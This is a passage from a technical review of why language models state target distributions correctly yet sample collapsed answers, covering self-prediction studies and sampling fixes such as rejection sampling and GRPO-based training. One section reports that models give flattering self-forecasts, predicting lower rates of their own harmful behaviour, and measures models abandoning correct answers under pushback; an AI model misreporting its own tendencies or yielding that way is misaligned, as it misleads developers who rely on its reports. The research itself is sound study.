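They estimated α from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings, using 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base. If β were 0.1, an α of 0.57 would multiply the gap in log-probability by 6.7. For a correct 70/30 split, the gap would grow from 0.85 to 5.7 nats, and B would appear about once in 300 draws.

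That calculation is only an illustration, because the estimate comes from ratings of written responses and developers use different values of β. The estimate also controls for correctness, but not for clarity or completeness. If clearer responses are more typical, some of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity.

Mistral's results are harder to explain this way. Public descriptions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 mention training on example answers but not RLHF, yet the tuned model's mean TV was 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base. OLMo-2 also got worse after training on example answers, before any preference training. If the descriptions of Mistral are accurate, biased preference ratings aren't necessary for the collapse, though they may add to it.

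Training on example answers can sharpen a model without any reward. It minimises −log π(x), where π(x) is the probability the model gives to the example answer x. If the data contain one answer per prompt, this loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1. If the same prompt appeared many times, with answer A in 70% of the examples and B in 30%, the loss would be lowest when the model gave them those same probabilities. Instruction data presumably contain few prompts repeated with different answers and very many questions with one good answer. Typicality could still contribute to the sharpening if people write or select typical answers as examples.

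The OLMo 3 digits suggest that post-training changed which digits were likely as well as sharpening the distribution, though this is only one model and one prompt. Sharpening raises probabilities to a power, which doesn't change their order, so the base model's most likely digit should remain the most likely. In the base model, 4 was slightly ahead of 3 (13.6% against 13.2%). After post-training, 3 had 69% and 4 had only 4%, behind 7 and 5.

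All comparisons between a base model and its tuned version use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o, which showed the 14.75-nat gap, has no public base version, so the claim that post-training caused its collapse is an inference from these smaller models.

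## Does the gap show that models cannot see their own output probabilities?

The gap does not show this, because the basic test does not require a model to predict its own answers. GPT-4o wrote that A had a probability of 0.70 and then answered A on all 200 calls. The 0.70 was correct because the prompt was about a draw between A and B, not about GPT-4o's answers. If someone had asked GPT-4o how often it would answer A over 200 separate calls, the correct reply would have been 100%.

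Knowing a target distribution, predicting one's own answers and controlling those answers are separate abilities, and each needs its own test:

| Ability | Test on the 70/30 draw | What success looks like for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | Ask how likely A is | It writes 70% |
| Self-prediction | Ask how often it would answer A over 200 separate calls | It writes 100% |
| Control | Ask for a draw many times, then change the target and repeat | It answers A on about 70% of calls, and the share moves with the target |

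The gap between stating and sampling compares knowledge with control, and leaves self-prediction untested.

A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Llama-3.1-8B came within 0.02 of the 70/30 target when it sampled, but that doesn't show that it could have forecast its own answers. A model with the right logits will sample well even if it can't report anything about them. A model could also forecast perfectly that its answers will collapse and still fail to sample from the target distribution.

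In two small models, the stated distributions were poor forecasts of the models' own answers. On the 100 opinion questions, Jang and colleagues measured the total variation distance (TV) between each model's stated distribution and its own pooled persona answers. The TV was 0.507 for Qwen3-8B and 0.556 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The same stated distributions were only about 0.24 from the real survey results for Americans, less than half as far. Differences between the persona prompts and the describing prompt may explain some of the distance, but the stated percentages look like estimates of public opinion rather than of the model's own answers.

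### When the two distributions disagree

Liu and colleagues focused on the mismatch between stated distributions and token probabilities. They asked three instruction-tuned models to answer World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of the 66 countries and regions the survey covers. Like Meister and colleagues, they compared the model's stated percentages, which they call its *knowledge distribution*, with the token probabilities of the answer letters, which they call its *behavior distribution*.

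The two distributions had the same most likely answer on 64.9% of questions for Qwen2.5-72B, 62.5% for Llama-3.1-70B and 60.5% for OLMo-3.1-32B. On average, their most likely answers differed on 37% of questions.

When a model's stated distribution and its token probabilities disagreed, neither was consistently the better guess about people's answers. Liu and colleagues scored each distribution's top answer against the most common human answer, with partial credit for a near miss on the scale. Both kinds of distribution scored between 0.75 and 0.81. The stated distribution did slightly better for Qwen and OLMo, and the token probabilities for Llama.

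The advantage of the stated distributions is in their spread. The researchers measured this with *normalised entropy*, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all n options are equally likely:

H = −Σ p ln p / ln n

Across six models and the three survey sets that Meister and colleagues had used, the average entropy was 0.85 for stated distributions, 0.75 for people and 0.32 for token probabilities. On a question with two options, these would be splits of about 72/28, 79/21 and 94/6. The models' stated distributions are therefore somewhat too flat, while their token probabilities are much too peaked. The World Values Survey shows the same pattern, with 0.83 to 0.87 for stated distributions, 0.77 for people and 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities.

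The 37% figure probably overstates the disagreement. When a stated distribution is nearly flat, say 27/26/24/23, a change of one or two points can change the top answer. Some of the peakedness may also come from the prompt's request for an answer from a "typical respondent", since always giving the most common answer is a reasonable way to be typical.

### Why Mongolia came second

Flat stated distributions can produce odd results. Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for distributions without naming a country in the prompt, then ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched. The alignment score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as more probability has to move, or has to move further, along the answer scale to make the distributions match. Mongolia came second with 0.888, just behind the United States with 0.892, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian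 text in training.

Mongolia's score is high mostly because Mongolian respondents spread their answers almost evenly over the options. A program that gave every option the same percentage, without reading the question, would score 0.863 for Mongolia, 0.800 for the United States and 0.750 for Myanmar. OLMo's stated distributions score 0.092 higher than that program for the United States but only 0.025 higher for Mongolia.

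As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose a weighted mixture of the two distributions:

mixture = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated distribution

The researchers choose w, the weight on the token probabilities, to keep the mixture close to the stated distribution, and add a penalty whenever the mixture's top answer differs from the top token. Suppose a model states 40/35/15/10 for options A to D, while its token probabilities are 21/65/10/4. With w at about 0.11, the mixture is roughly 38/38/14/9, with B just ahead of A and the overall shape almost unchanged. The researchers fit one weight for each model and survey set, so for some questions the weight is larger than necessary to match the top token.

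Across the six models, the stated distribution's top answer matched the top token on 71.6% of questions, and the mixture's top answer did on 95.6%. However, the mixture matched people slightly less well, as the mean TV rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Under the mixture, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo, and by an average of 11.3 places across the six models.

Liu and colleagues also checked the rankings against BLEnD, a test of everyday cultural knowledge that covers 11 of the countries. If alignment scores reflect what a model knows about a country, they should be higher for countries where the model answers more BLEnD questions correctly. The mixture's scores had a higher correlation with BLEnD accuracy than the stated distribution's in 10 of 12 comparisons. But scores from the raw token probabilities also had a higher correlation than the stated distribution's in 9 of the 12,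 so the mixture may do better because it includes those probabilities. The sample of 11 countries is also small.

It is hard to call any of these distributions the model's view. When the prompt names a country, both the stated distribution and the token probabilities are about the people who live there. Even when it names none, the prompt for percentages asks for an estimate based on "how humans may respond", so the stated distribution is the model's estimate of other people's answers. The token probabilities can more reasonably be called the model's own answer, since they determine what users receive. But users at temperature 0 see only the top answer, which can change when the options appear in a different order. The mixture is a statistic that researchers compute from the two measurements, with a weight on the token probabilities that ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on books to 0.89 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash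 on American opinions. It seems safer to name each distribution after how it was obtained, and to use the token probabilities for questions about what a model will answer.

Either way, the 37% is not a rate of failed self-predictions, because Liu and colleagues never asked the models to predict themselves.

### What there is to see

The decoding software adds the token it draws to the text, but not the token's probability. In the text, an A drawn with probability 0.51 looks the same as an A drawn with near certainty. Later steps can still use the intermediate values that the network computed at earlier positions, and those values carry much of the information that went into the logits. So a model could in principle report later in the same conversation that a choice had been close.

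In a new call, even those intermediate values are gone, and the model must predict what it would do from the text of the new prompt alone. Tests of stating and sampling use separate calls, so any self-prediction in them would be a forecast of this kind, which an outsider might make equally well.

Suppose GPT-4o predicted that it would usually answer 42 when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100. It would be right, but anyone who has read about language models might guess the same. The most common answers from the five other models that Jang and colleagues tested were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. General knowledge about language models would suggest the same number for all of them, but a model with access to its own tendencies should be able to predict its own most common answer.

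For this reason, the main control in the field requires a model to predict its own behavior better than another model can predict it from the same information.

### Early tests of self-prediction

In 2024, Laine and colleagues asked models to predict their own outputs as part of the Situational Awareness Dataset, a set of tests. Several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). That result alone doesn't show whether the models knew something about themselves or made good guesses about language models in general.

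Binder and colleagues added the missing comparison later that year, in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate than the second's, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Binder and colleagues concluded that the first model had privileged access to information about itself that its behaviour alone didn't reveal.

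Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) offer another explanation for a model's advantage at predicting its own behavior. Models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. We should therefore expect some advantage at self-prediction even if the model uses no information about its internal states. A fair test compares a model's predictions of itself with a nearly identical model's predictions of it, and Song and colleagues found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

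The tests compared the judgments models gave when asked about linguistic matters, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. A model's judgments tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned, but doesn't accept that these experiments show a model monitoring its own processing. This distinction is useful for understanding the sampling gap. A model might predict "I'd say A" simply because the description of the task makes A the most likely continuation, without detecting how large that probability is.

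### Can models forecast their own answer rates?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict how often they behave in a certain way, rather than what they will answer in a single case. Across nine evaluations, they measured how often each model showed a given behaviour under various conditions and asked it to predict those rates. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. The models came from six developers and included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

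These are the average correlations between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no relation:

| Who predicts, and from what | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, given its own rates under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 about the model, given the same record | 0.28 |
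| The model about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, given the same questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| No prediction: the average measured rates of other models | 0.53 |

The measured rates contain some chance error, so even a perfect predictor's correlation with them would be below 1. After accounting for this, the typical self-prediction from exact questions reached only about 27% of the achievable correlation.

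More information improved the predictions, but asking a model about itself did not. The models did about as well when the prompt asked about AI agents in general, and Claude Sonnet 4 made better use of a model's record than the model itself did. The 0.35 for other models is slightly inflated relative to the self-predictions, because averaging several predictions removes some of their noise. In a comparison without this problem, Blandfort and Pawar found that each model's answers were barely more correlated with its own behaviour (0.27) than with the behaviour of other models (0.25).

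A test like this can find self-knowledge only where models differ. On plain capability, models largely struggle with the same subjects, and only about 4% of the reliable variation is specific to the individual model. On some tests of agents that must follow a policy, nearly all of the variation is. After removing what other models' behaviour predicts, Blandfort and Pawar found that self-predictions from exact questions still added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12. This might come from self-knowledge or from reading the questions well.

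When a description asked about "you" instead of AI agents in general, the predicted rates of harmful behaviours did fall, by 0.15 on average. A developer who asks a model how often it would lie will therefore get a number that is flattering as well as uninformative. There was no sign that the frontier models were better. On four evaluations that suited all the models, their self-predictions from descriptions had a correlation only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', although the margin of error allows for a modest improvement.

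In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. One of their tasks resembles forecasting an answer frequency. They gave a model an ethical dilemma with two options, let it reason before choosing, and averaged its choice probabilities over ten runs. They then asked it to predict, without reasoning, which option it would choose after reasoning. As a baseline, they also had it choose immediately.

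GPT-5.2's predictions were closer in KL divergence to its reasoned choices than its immediate choices were. The prediction prompt therefore brought out something that an immediate choice did not, but this need not be self-knowledge. In a separate analysis of Qwen3-32B, the researchers found that the prediction prompt made the network spread its attention over more of the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis. Asking what a careful person would decide might have the same effect. Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general would be a good control for this.

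Across all their tasks, Naphade and colleagues found that models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This seems to contradict *Strangers to Themselves*, but their test is easier to pass. It includes tasks such as guessing a secret word from the model's own clues, and it compares each model with an average of its peers rather than with a very similar model, so it doesn't address Song and colleagues' objection about similarity.

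The two papers also asked about different things. Naphade and colleagues mostly asked about a response to one prompt, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates over many questions. To explain their results, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that a property of the next response is already present in the network's activations as it produces that response, whereas a rate over many situations isn't present in any single run. If they are right, the frequency of A in a 70/30 draw should be one of the easier things to report, because when the answer is one token, a single run of the network determines it.

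### Teaching a model to report its probabilities

Geiping (2026) asked models about their output probabilities directly in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*. Geiping quoted a word from earlier in the conversation and asked what probability the model had assigned, at that point, to the token that came next. Other questions were about the entropy of the model's prediction, or its strongest prediction that didn't come true. The researcher can read the exact answer to each question from the network.

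Models at first had little success answering questions about their output probabilities, so Geiping trained them to do it. Because training changes the network and therefore the correct answers, he took each correct answer from the same run of the network that he was training on. The results below are for LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small open model, after this training. The baseline is a lookup table that always gives the most common training answer for the same word and type of question.

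| Question | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model, where the table is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token that came next | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 22% | 54% | 52% |
| Strongest prediction that didn't come true | 14% | 68% | 68% |

The figures are shares of correct answers. When asked for the probability, the model had to give the right whole percentage between 0 and 99, so a wrong answer could still be close.

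This is good evidence that the architecture allows such reports. It is weaker evidence of privileged access, because beating a lookup table is easier than beating another model that has read the same text. A good outside reader can often tell that the next word was hard to predict, and Geiping's definition explicitly allows for states that an outsider could infer.

Another of his experiments deals with this problem by changing the internal state without changing the text. LFM2.5 is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. When two experts are nearly tied, rounding differences between two ways of running the model can change which one ranks first, and an outsider could not tell which one it was from the text. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but it was effectively guessing between them.

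Larger changes gave a more encouraging result. When Geiping forced the model to use different experts, the models he had trained in conversation stayed well above chance at naming them, except when the replacement was completely random. Some reports therefore seem to depend on the internal state and not only on the text, but he didn't show the same for output probabilities.

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on 30,000 examples that each showed a prompt and asked about a property of the model's own next response, such as its second word. On new categories, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, while always giving the most common answer would score 43.2%. The other three models improved too. This replicates the finding that models can learn to predict their own responses, but a comparison with the untrained model doesn't rule out that an outsider could have learned the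 same thing. The training barely improved the models' predictions of rates across situations.

They also trained models on their own rates, asking, for example, how many of 100 similar questions they would answer with "yes". On 40 new categories, the correlation between predicted and actual tendency to agree rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The training also changed how the models behaved, Llama most of all, so the rates in the training data were partly out of date by the end. Training GPT-4o to report that it always answers A might likewise change its answers, so the researcher would have to count them again.

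None of this training was meant to give models control over their probabilities. A model can correctly report the entropy of its distribution even when that distribution is entirely wrong.

### Telling GPT-4o what it does

Jang and colleagues came at the problem from the other side. Their feedback prompt told GPT-4o, for example, that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of earlier runs, and that this was far from the target. The model no longer needed to see its own output probabilities, because the prompt contained the resulting frequencies. These are the TVs for each target:

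| Target | Plain request | Report of its own frequencies | Apology, no frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equal | 0.743 | 0.655 | 0.685 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.305 | 0.295 |
| 70/30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Two-peaked | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Skewed, five options | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The report of GPT-4o's past answer frequencies reduced the error on two targets and did not change it on the other three. The frequencies may have contributed little to that improvement, because the prompt with an apology had almost the same effect and contained no information about past answers. When the report referred to "the assistant" instead of "you", the error on the equal choice fell further, to 0.590, but the error on the coin rose to 0.500.

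If GPT-4o had failed only because it didn't know what it was doing, telling it should have helped on every target, but it didn't. The test therefore shows a lack of control, but it gives little evidence about whether GPT-4o can see its own output probabilities, since it doesn't show whether GPT-4o could have predicted the 94.5% without help.

The test also gives the model less help than it seems to. Every call received the same report, which wasn't updated as new answers came in. Suppose a model reads that it has answered A on all 200 calls and sensibly replies with B. If it does this on every call, the result is 100% B, which has a TV of 0.7 from the 70/30 target and is worse than before. Each call still has to draw B with probability 0.3, and that instruction was already in the prompt. Knowing its past frequencies doesn't give the model a way to produce the right token probabilities.

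A running record of the draws, like the one Gu and colleagues supplied, is more useful because it often shows which single answer would restore the balance.

### No access, no control, or no reason to look?

These experiments leave three explanations of why a model's statements don't match its own answers, and more than one may be true.

The first explanation is that models have no access to their output probabilities. This is hard to maintain as a claim about all models, because Geiping's results show that a small model learned to report some facts about its predictions. The claim is better supported for models without such training. It fits Song and colleagues' results on language and most of what Blandfort and Pawar found, although they tested rates over many questions and not the probabilities of a single answer.

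Models might instead be able to see their output probabilities but not control them. GPT-4o could then predict that it was about to answer A yet again, and would still answer A. The feedback test supports the claim that models lack control. Naphade and colleagues found some evidence that models have access, but in other models and on other tasks. None of these studies had one model both forecast its 200 draws and try to correct them, which would be needed to support this explanation.

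The simplest explanation is that a model doesn't need its output probabilities to answer a question about the world, and using them would usually make its answer worse. For the 70/30 draw, GPT-4o would have to replace a correct 0.70 with a number very close to 1. On Meister and colleagues' survey questions, GPT-4's error would more than double. A model is therefore right to ignore its output probabilities when it describes a coin or a country, even if it could report them. This explains the distributions that models state without assuming anything about whether they can see their output probabilities. *Strangers to Themselves* asked models directly about their own behaviour, so this explanation can't account for their poor forecasts there.

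## Can a model be made to sample what it states?

The easiest fix is to ask the model for the probabilities and then use a few lines of ordinary code to pick an answer with those weights. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, and on their synthetic targets the only remaining error was due to chance.

A repair that changes only one part of the process also tests whether the fault lies in that part. Here the code replaced only the draw and nearly all the error disappeared, so GPT-4o must have read those targets correctly. On surveys, the same repair leaves much of the error. GPT-4o's stated percentages had a TV of 0.22 from the Pew results, and a million draws from those percentages would have the same TV.

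Drawing answers in software can also lose the correlation between a simulated person's answers. Suppose half of a population supports two policies and the other half opposes both. A model correctly states 50% support for each policy, and a program draws each person's two answers separately. About a quarter of the simulated people will then support only the first policy and another quarter only the second, though nobody in the real population holds either combination. The program could instead draw the first answer, add it to the prompt, and ask for new percentages for the second question. This takes more model calls, and it works only if the new percentages reflect how the two opinions are correlated in the population.

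Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues' method, applies the same idea to requests where the possible answers aren't listed in advance. The prompt asks for several candidate answers in one call, with a probability for each, and the final answer is drawn from them. Arabi and colleagues point out that its evaluation was mainly about variety and about distributions a model has already learned from its training text. The only target distribution set by a prompt was that of a fair die.

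Arabi and colleagues tried the method on harder dictated targets, asking Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for five outcomes with probabilities. With one list per target, most lists were unreadable, and the median excess TV was about 0.95, much worse than the 0.59 from asking for a draw. For 14 of the 100 targets, the published prompt produced only impossible outcomes. Only pooling ten lists, at 0.52, did better than asking for a draw. These results don't contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested much larger models, where the method helps more.

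A short list of outcomes can produce poor samples even when every probability in it is correct. For a geometric distribution with p = 0.155, the five most likely outcomes have a total probability of only 57%. A program that samples from a list of those five never produces the remaining 43%, so its total variation distance (TV) from the true distribution is 0.43.

### Accepting and rejecting coin flips

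Xiao and colleagues accept that a program could do all the sampling, but they wanted a method that keeps the model involved. Their *verbalized rejection sampling* adapts a standard statistical technique that turns draws from one distribution into draws from another. Suppose the target is 70% heads. A program flips a fair coin, and the prompt gives the model descriptions of the target and the fair coin, along with the result of the flip. The model writes some reasoning and then accepts or rejects the flip. If it rejects, the program flips again.

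The correct probability of accepting a result x is

target(x) / (M × proposal(x))

where M is the largest value of target(x) / proposal(x). For heads this ratio is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and for tails it is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so M is 1.4. The model should accept heads always and tails with probability 0.6/1.4, or 3/7. Out of 1,000 flips, about 500 are heads and the model keeps them all. It keeps about 214 of the 500 tails. Heads are then 500 of the 714 accepted flips, which is 70%.

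This cut the average TV of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct across four wordings from 0.196 to 0.060, where a perfect sampler would have about 0.03. Llama's error also varied less with the wording, ranging from 0.05 to 0.08 instead of 0.12 to 0.25. The error of GPT-4.1-nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B fell too, in most cases by more than half.

This is puzzling, because accepting tails with probability 3/7 is itself a biased random draw, which is exactly what these models are bad at. Part of the answer is arithmetic. If the model always accepts heads and accepts tails with probability a, the share of heads is

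1 / (1 + a)

When a is 3/7, the share of heads is 70%. If the model accepts tails ten percentage points too often, so that a is 0.529, the share falls to 65.4%, an error of less than five points. For small errors, the error in the share is about p² times the error in a, where p is the target probability of the more likely outcome. The error therefore shrinks to about half at p = 0.7 and a quarter at p = 0.5, but hardly shrinks at p = 0.99.

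When the target is a fair coin, the model only has to accept every flip, and the program supplies all the randomness. Xiao and colleagues derive how large the model's bias can be before direct sampling might do better, assuming the bias is the same size in both methods. With fair-coin proposals, the limit for a target probability p works out to 1/p − 1, which falls from 0.43 at 70% to 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%.

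The prompt also mattered. In one experiment, the researchers removed the outside randomness by always proposing a 1, and chose targets whose correct acceptance probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The prompt was then just an odd way to ask for an ordinary biased draw. Llama's mean TV was 0.117, compared with 0.196 for the plain request, although its reasoning was often wrong. It tended to compute target(x) / proposal(x) and leave out M, so in the worked case it would have tried to keep 60% of the tails instead of 43%.

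Correcting this mistake by telling Llama in the prompt how to use M raised the error without outside randomness to 0.183, nearly as high as for direct sampling. The error of the full method rose slightly, from 0.060 to 0.073.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is the main source of the improvement. This is clearly true with the corrected prompt, where the wording alone achieved almost nothing. But the wording alone accounts for over half of the improvement with the original prompt, and nobody has explained why it helps.

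The method also needs a model whose decisions vary. If a fully collapsed model rejected tails every time, the result would be 100% heads, as before. If it accepted tails every time, the result would be a fair coin, with a TV of 0.2 from the target. GPT-4o was not among the four models tested, but its constant answers to the 70/30 choice suggest it might behave in one of these ways.

The average number of calls per accepted draw is M, which depends on the target. With evenly distributed proposals, a 70/30 draw takes 1.4 calls on average, and a draw from five options takes 4.5 if the target gives one of them 90%. Xiao and colleagues mostly tested draws with two outcomes, but they also report improvements on binomial distributions, which count the successes in a series of trials.

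### Random strings

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2026) have the model write a string of characters before it draws a sample. Arabi and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that prompting can improve sampling.

A string can be a better source of randomness than a single number because biases in its characters can cancel out. For example, a model could turn each character into a number, add the numbers, and answer A if the total is odd. If each number is odd with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the total is odd with probability 0.48 after two characters and 0.5 to six decimal places after ten. For a 70/30 draw, the model could use the last digit of the total, answering A for seven of the digits and B for the other three.

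But the characters a language model writes are not independent. A model that wrote the same string on every call would get the same total and give the same answer. *Mutual Debiasing* found that models' strings favour some characters. The model also has to do the arithmetic correctly. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the smallest Qwen3 models failed even when the prompt supplied a genuinely random number.

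Adding a random string to the prompt isn't enough to make a model sample what it states. Arabi and colleagues put 16 random characters at the start of each prompt for the 1.5B model and asked for a draw as usual. The median excess TV was 0.546. It was 0.542 when every prompt had the same string, so randomizing the string did not help. The method is a simplified version of *seed conditioning*, from *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which also puts random strings in the training data so that a model can learn to use them.

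### Shuffling the questions between personas

Simulated surveys offer another source of variety, because researchers can word a question in many ways. Jang and colleagues used this for simulations that need one answer per persona. In each call, a program picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question, and one of three places for the persona in the prompt, which gives 36 possible combinations. Each persona still takes only one call.

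On the 100 Pew questions, this lowered GPT-4o's mean TV from 0.46 to 0.36. That is a real improvement, but the 0.22 from asking for percentages is still far better. On a subset of 13 questions chosen in advance, the researchers switched the changes on separately:

| What varied between calls | Mean TV |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.481 |
| Option order | 0.416 |
| Question phrasing | 0.422 |
| Order and phrasing | 0.375 |
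| Order, phrasing and place of the persona | 0.374 |

Changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words achieved only 13% of the full improvement. Raising the temperature to 1.5 achieved about 15%.

The shuffling might only add noise. Almost any extra spread lowers the TV when the baseline is collapsed, and a model that always picked the first option would look varied once the order changed. Jang and colleagues therefore checked what the pooled answers were moving towards. For Qwen3-8B, their TV from the model's own stated distribution fell from 0.507 to 0.291, and they ended up closer to that distribution than to an even split (0.360). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern. With GPT-4o, the simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the right direction on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16, though a gain of three questions is weak evidence.

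So the shuffling probably brings out some of the model's information about opinion, but the procedure has no target distribution, and nothing in it ensures that the pooled frequencies are right. On questions with only two options, it worsened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's TV from 0.150 to 0.222 and didn't help Qwen3-8B. It also seems poorly suited to a stated 70/30 draw, because a model that always picks the more likely option will pick A wherever the prompt puts it.

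### Training on the probabilities

All these methods leave the model's weights alone. Training can change the token probabilities themselves, and the most direct way is to minimise the *cross-entropy* between the target q and the model's distribution π:

loss = −Σ q(x) ln π(x)

For the 70/30 target, the loss is −0.7 ln π(A) − 0.3 ln π(B), which is lowest when π(A) is 0.7 and π(B) is 0.3. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduced this approach for language models whose answers vary too little.

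Arabi and colleagues used it as a baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 80 targets from five families: coin, binomial, geometric, Poisson and *Zipf* distributions. In a Zipf distribution, probabilities fall with rank and leave a long tail of rare outcomes. The model fitted its training targets very well, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 10 percentage points. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, fell by 23 points.

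The damage may be due more to the training setup than to cross-entropy. The researchers didn't tune the cross-entropy training to protect other abilities. They used a learning rate five times that of their own method and no penalty for moving away from the original model. The 2024 work trained only a small set of added weights, for at most 50 steps, and reported little change on a test of general conversation.

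A model can be trained either on the target probabilities or on samples drawn from them. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tried both, using prompts that name a distribution and its parameters. One version trains on the correct next-token probabilities, such as 0.12 for a first digit of 1 when drawing uniformly from the integers 1 to 100. The other draws an answer from the target distribution and trains on it as text. According to Arabi and colleagues, the fine-tuned models sampled more accurately than the originals, including on distribution families and parameters absent from training.

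*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2026) also trains models on samples, to cover the whole range of a distribution. Arabi and colleagues took many of their targets from its collection of tasks, the Spectrum Suite.

Samples are more widely available than probabilities, since survey files consist of individual answers. But if a prompt appears in training with only one answer, the model learns to give that answer every time. Ordinary instruction data can have this effect. Sample-based training therefore needs many answers per prompt, or enough different prompts that the model can't memorise the answer to each.

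### Why one score for the whole group teaches nothing

Unlike cross-entropy, which needs the model's probability for every possible outcome, reinforcement learning needs only samples from the model and a way to score them. Arabi and colleagues built on *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common method for training models to reason. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, gives each one a reward, and subtracts the group's mean reward to get that answer's *advantage*. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

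It seems natural to score the group by its distance from the target and give every answer that score. Suppose the target is 70/30 and ten draws give nine As and one B. The TV is 0.2, so each answer gets a reward of −0.2. The mean is also −0.2, and every advantage is

−0.2 − (−0.2) = 0

The same thing happens with any group and any score, because subtracting the mean removes any number that all the answers share. In a ten-step trial, Arabi and colleagues recorded a gradient of exactly zero at every step.

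They then split 256 draws into four subgroups of 64, scored each subgroup, and subtracted the mean of the four scores from each score. This now gave a signal, but a crude one, because every answer in a subgroup with a good score got the same credit, including answers that were already too common. The median TV on the targets outside the Zipf family was 0.55 both before and after training.

On families absent from training, the subgroup scores did better than this suggests, removing 25% to 31% of the excess TV across five group sizes. The researchers' own method removed 34% to 39%, and the margins of error overlap. So the model does learn something from the repaired version of a shared score, though it learns nothing from a shared score in ordinary GRPO.

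### The witness advantage

To give each answer its own credit, Arabi and colleagues start from the squared distance between the model's distribution and the target:

D = Σ (π(x) − q(x))²

Its derivative with respect to π(x) is 2(π(x) − q(x)). To reduce D, training should therefore push each outcome in proportion to 2(q(x) − π(x)), which is positive for an outcome that the model produces too rarely and negative for one that it produces too often. The model's probability π(x) is unknown, but the other draws in the group give an estimate of it. The *witness advantage* of an answer x is

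2 × (q(x) − share of the other draws that gave x)

The name comes from the "witness function" in statistics, which marks where two distributions differ.

In the same ten draws, eight of the other nine draws match each A, so each A's advantage is 2 × (0.7 − 8/9) = −0.38. No other draw matches the single B, so its advantage is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = +0.60. GRPO then subtracts the group mean of −0.28, which leaves about −0.10 for each A and +0.88 for the B, so training correctly makes B more likely.

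An answer doesn't count towards its own share because every answer matches itself, and counting that match would push the model to concentrate on fewer outcomes. Subtracting the group mean brings back a little of this push. For a 70/30 target and groups of 64, the formula settles at 70.3% A instead of 70%, which hardly matters.

The size of the advantage matters for rare outcomes. Arabi and colleagues also tested a version that kept only the advantage's sign, which shows whether an outcome is too common or too rare but not by how much. An outcome with a target probability of 0.001 counts as too rare if it is absent from the 63 other draws and too common if it appears even once. The sign therefore carries no information about the target, and training on it raises the outcome's probability to about ten times its target. On the Zipf training targets, the median TV ended at 0.60 with signs alone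 and at 0.10 with the full advantage.

Rewarding the model for spread-out probabilities, without giving it a target distribution, was worse than no training, raising the median excess TV from 0.477 to 0.663 on the training targets outside the Zipf family. Some targets, such as the coin with a 0.005 probability of heads, are less random than the model's output was before this training.

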